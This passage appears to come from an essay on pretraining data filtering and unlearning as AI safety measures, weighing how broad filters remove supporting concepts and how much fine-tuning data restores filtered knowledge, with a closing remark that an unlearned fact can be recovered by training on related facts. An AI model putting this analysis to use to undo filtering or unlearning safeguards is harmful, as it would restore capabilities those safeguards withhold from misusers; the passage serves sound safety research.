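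However, a domain also provides the concepts a model needs to make sense of each fact in it. A narrow filter might remove only Pärt's birthplace, while a broad one removes everything about Estonia. After training on fifty sentences about his birth, both models might answer "Paide". The narrowly filtered model can also identify Paide as a town in Järva County, but the other has little information about it beyond the name.

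Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, could produce medical words but almost always used them wrongly. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models had also lost many of the distinctions within medicine. A probe could tell medical text from other text almost as well in these models as in the unfiltered one, but it did much worse at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease.

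Losing concepts probably affects a model's ability to use a fact more than its ability to recall it. In the earlier toy calculation, a model with no information about the answer needed only 50% more exposures than one that favoured Tallinn, and Llama learned most of the medical codes even though they are arbitrary.

Using the fact to answer the county question is harder, because the model also needs to know that Paide is in Järva County. The broad filter removed that fact too, so the trainer has to restore both. The model would then have to combine two newly trained facts, which Balesni and colleagues' models could not do without a chain of thought. If the model can write out its reasoning, the trainer may need only another few dozen sentences to restore the second fact.

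One result suggests that knowing related concepts doesn't make a filtered subject much easier to learn. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences as well as biology, so the model lost many ideas that help with biology. Yet it needed only 8% more biology text than the weakly filtered model to catch up. If neighbouring subjects made biology much easier to learn, the difference should have been larger. But catching up was measured by loss on articles, which is a poor measure of whether a model can reason with what it has learned, and the fine-tuning text was long enough to teach many of the missing ideas.

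Training data also costs more when the gap is larger. Fifty sentences about Pärt cost almost nothing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, and cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the benchmark they used and its accompanying datasets.

But whoever writes those sentences must already know where he was born, so they gain only what the model can do with the fact, such as combining it with other facts or using it in a longer task. Training on a whole domain can give people more, because they can use papers they have never read and then ask the model questions they couldn't answer themselves.

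Someone who doesn't know where Pärt was born might still bring back "Paide" in an unlearned model by training it on other composers' birthplaces.
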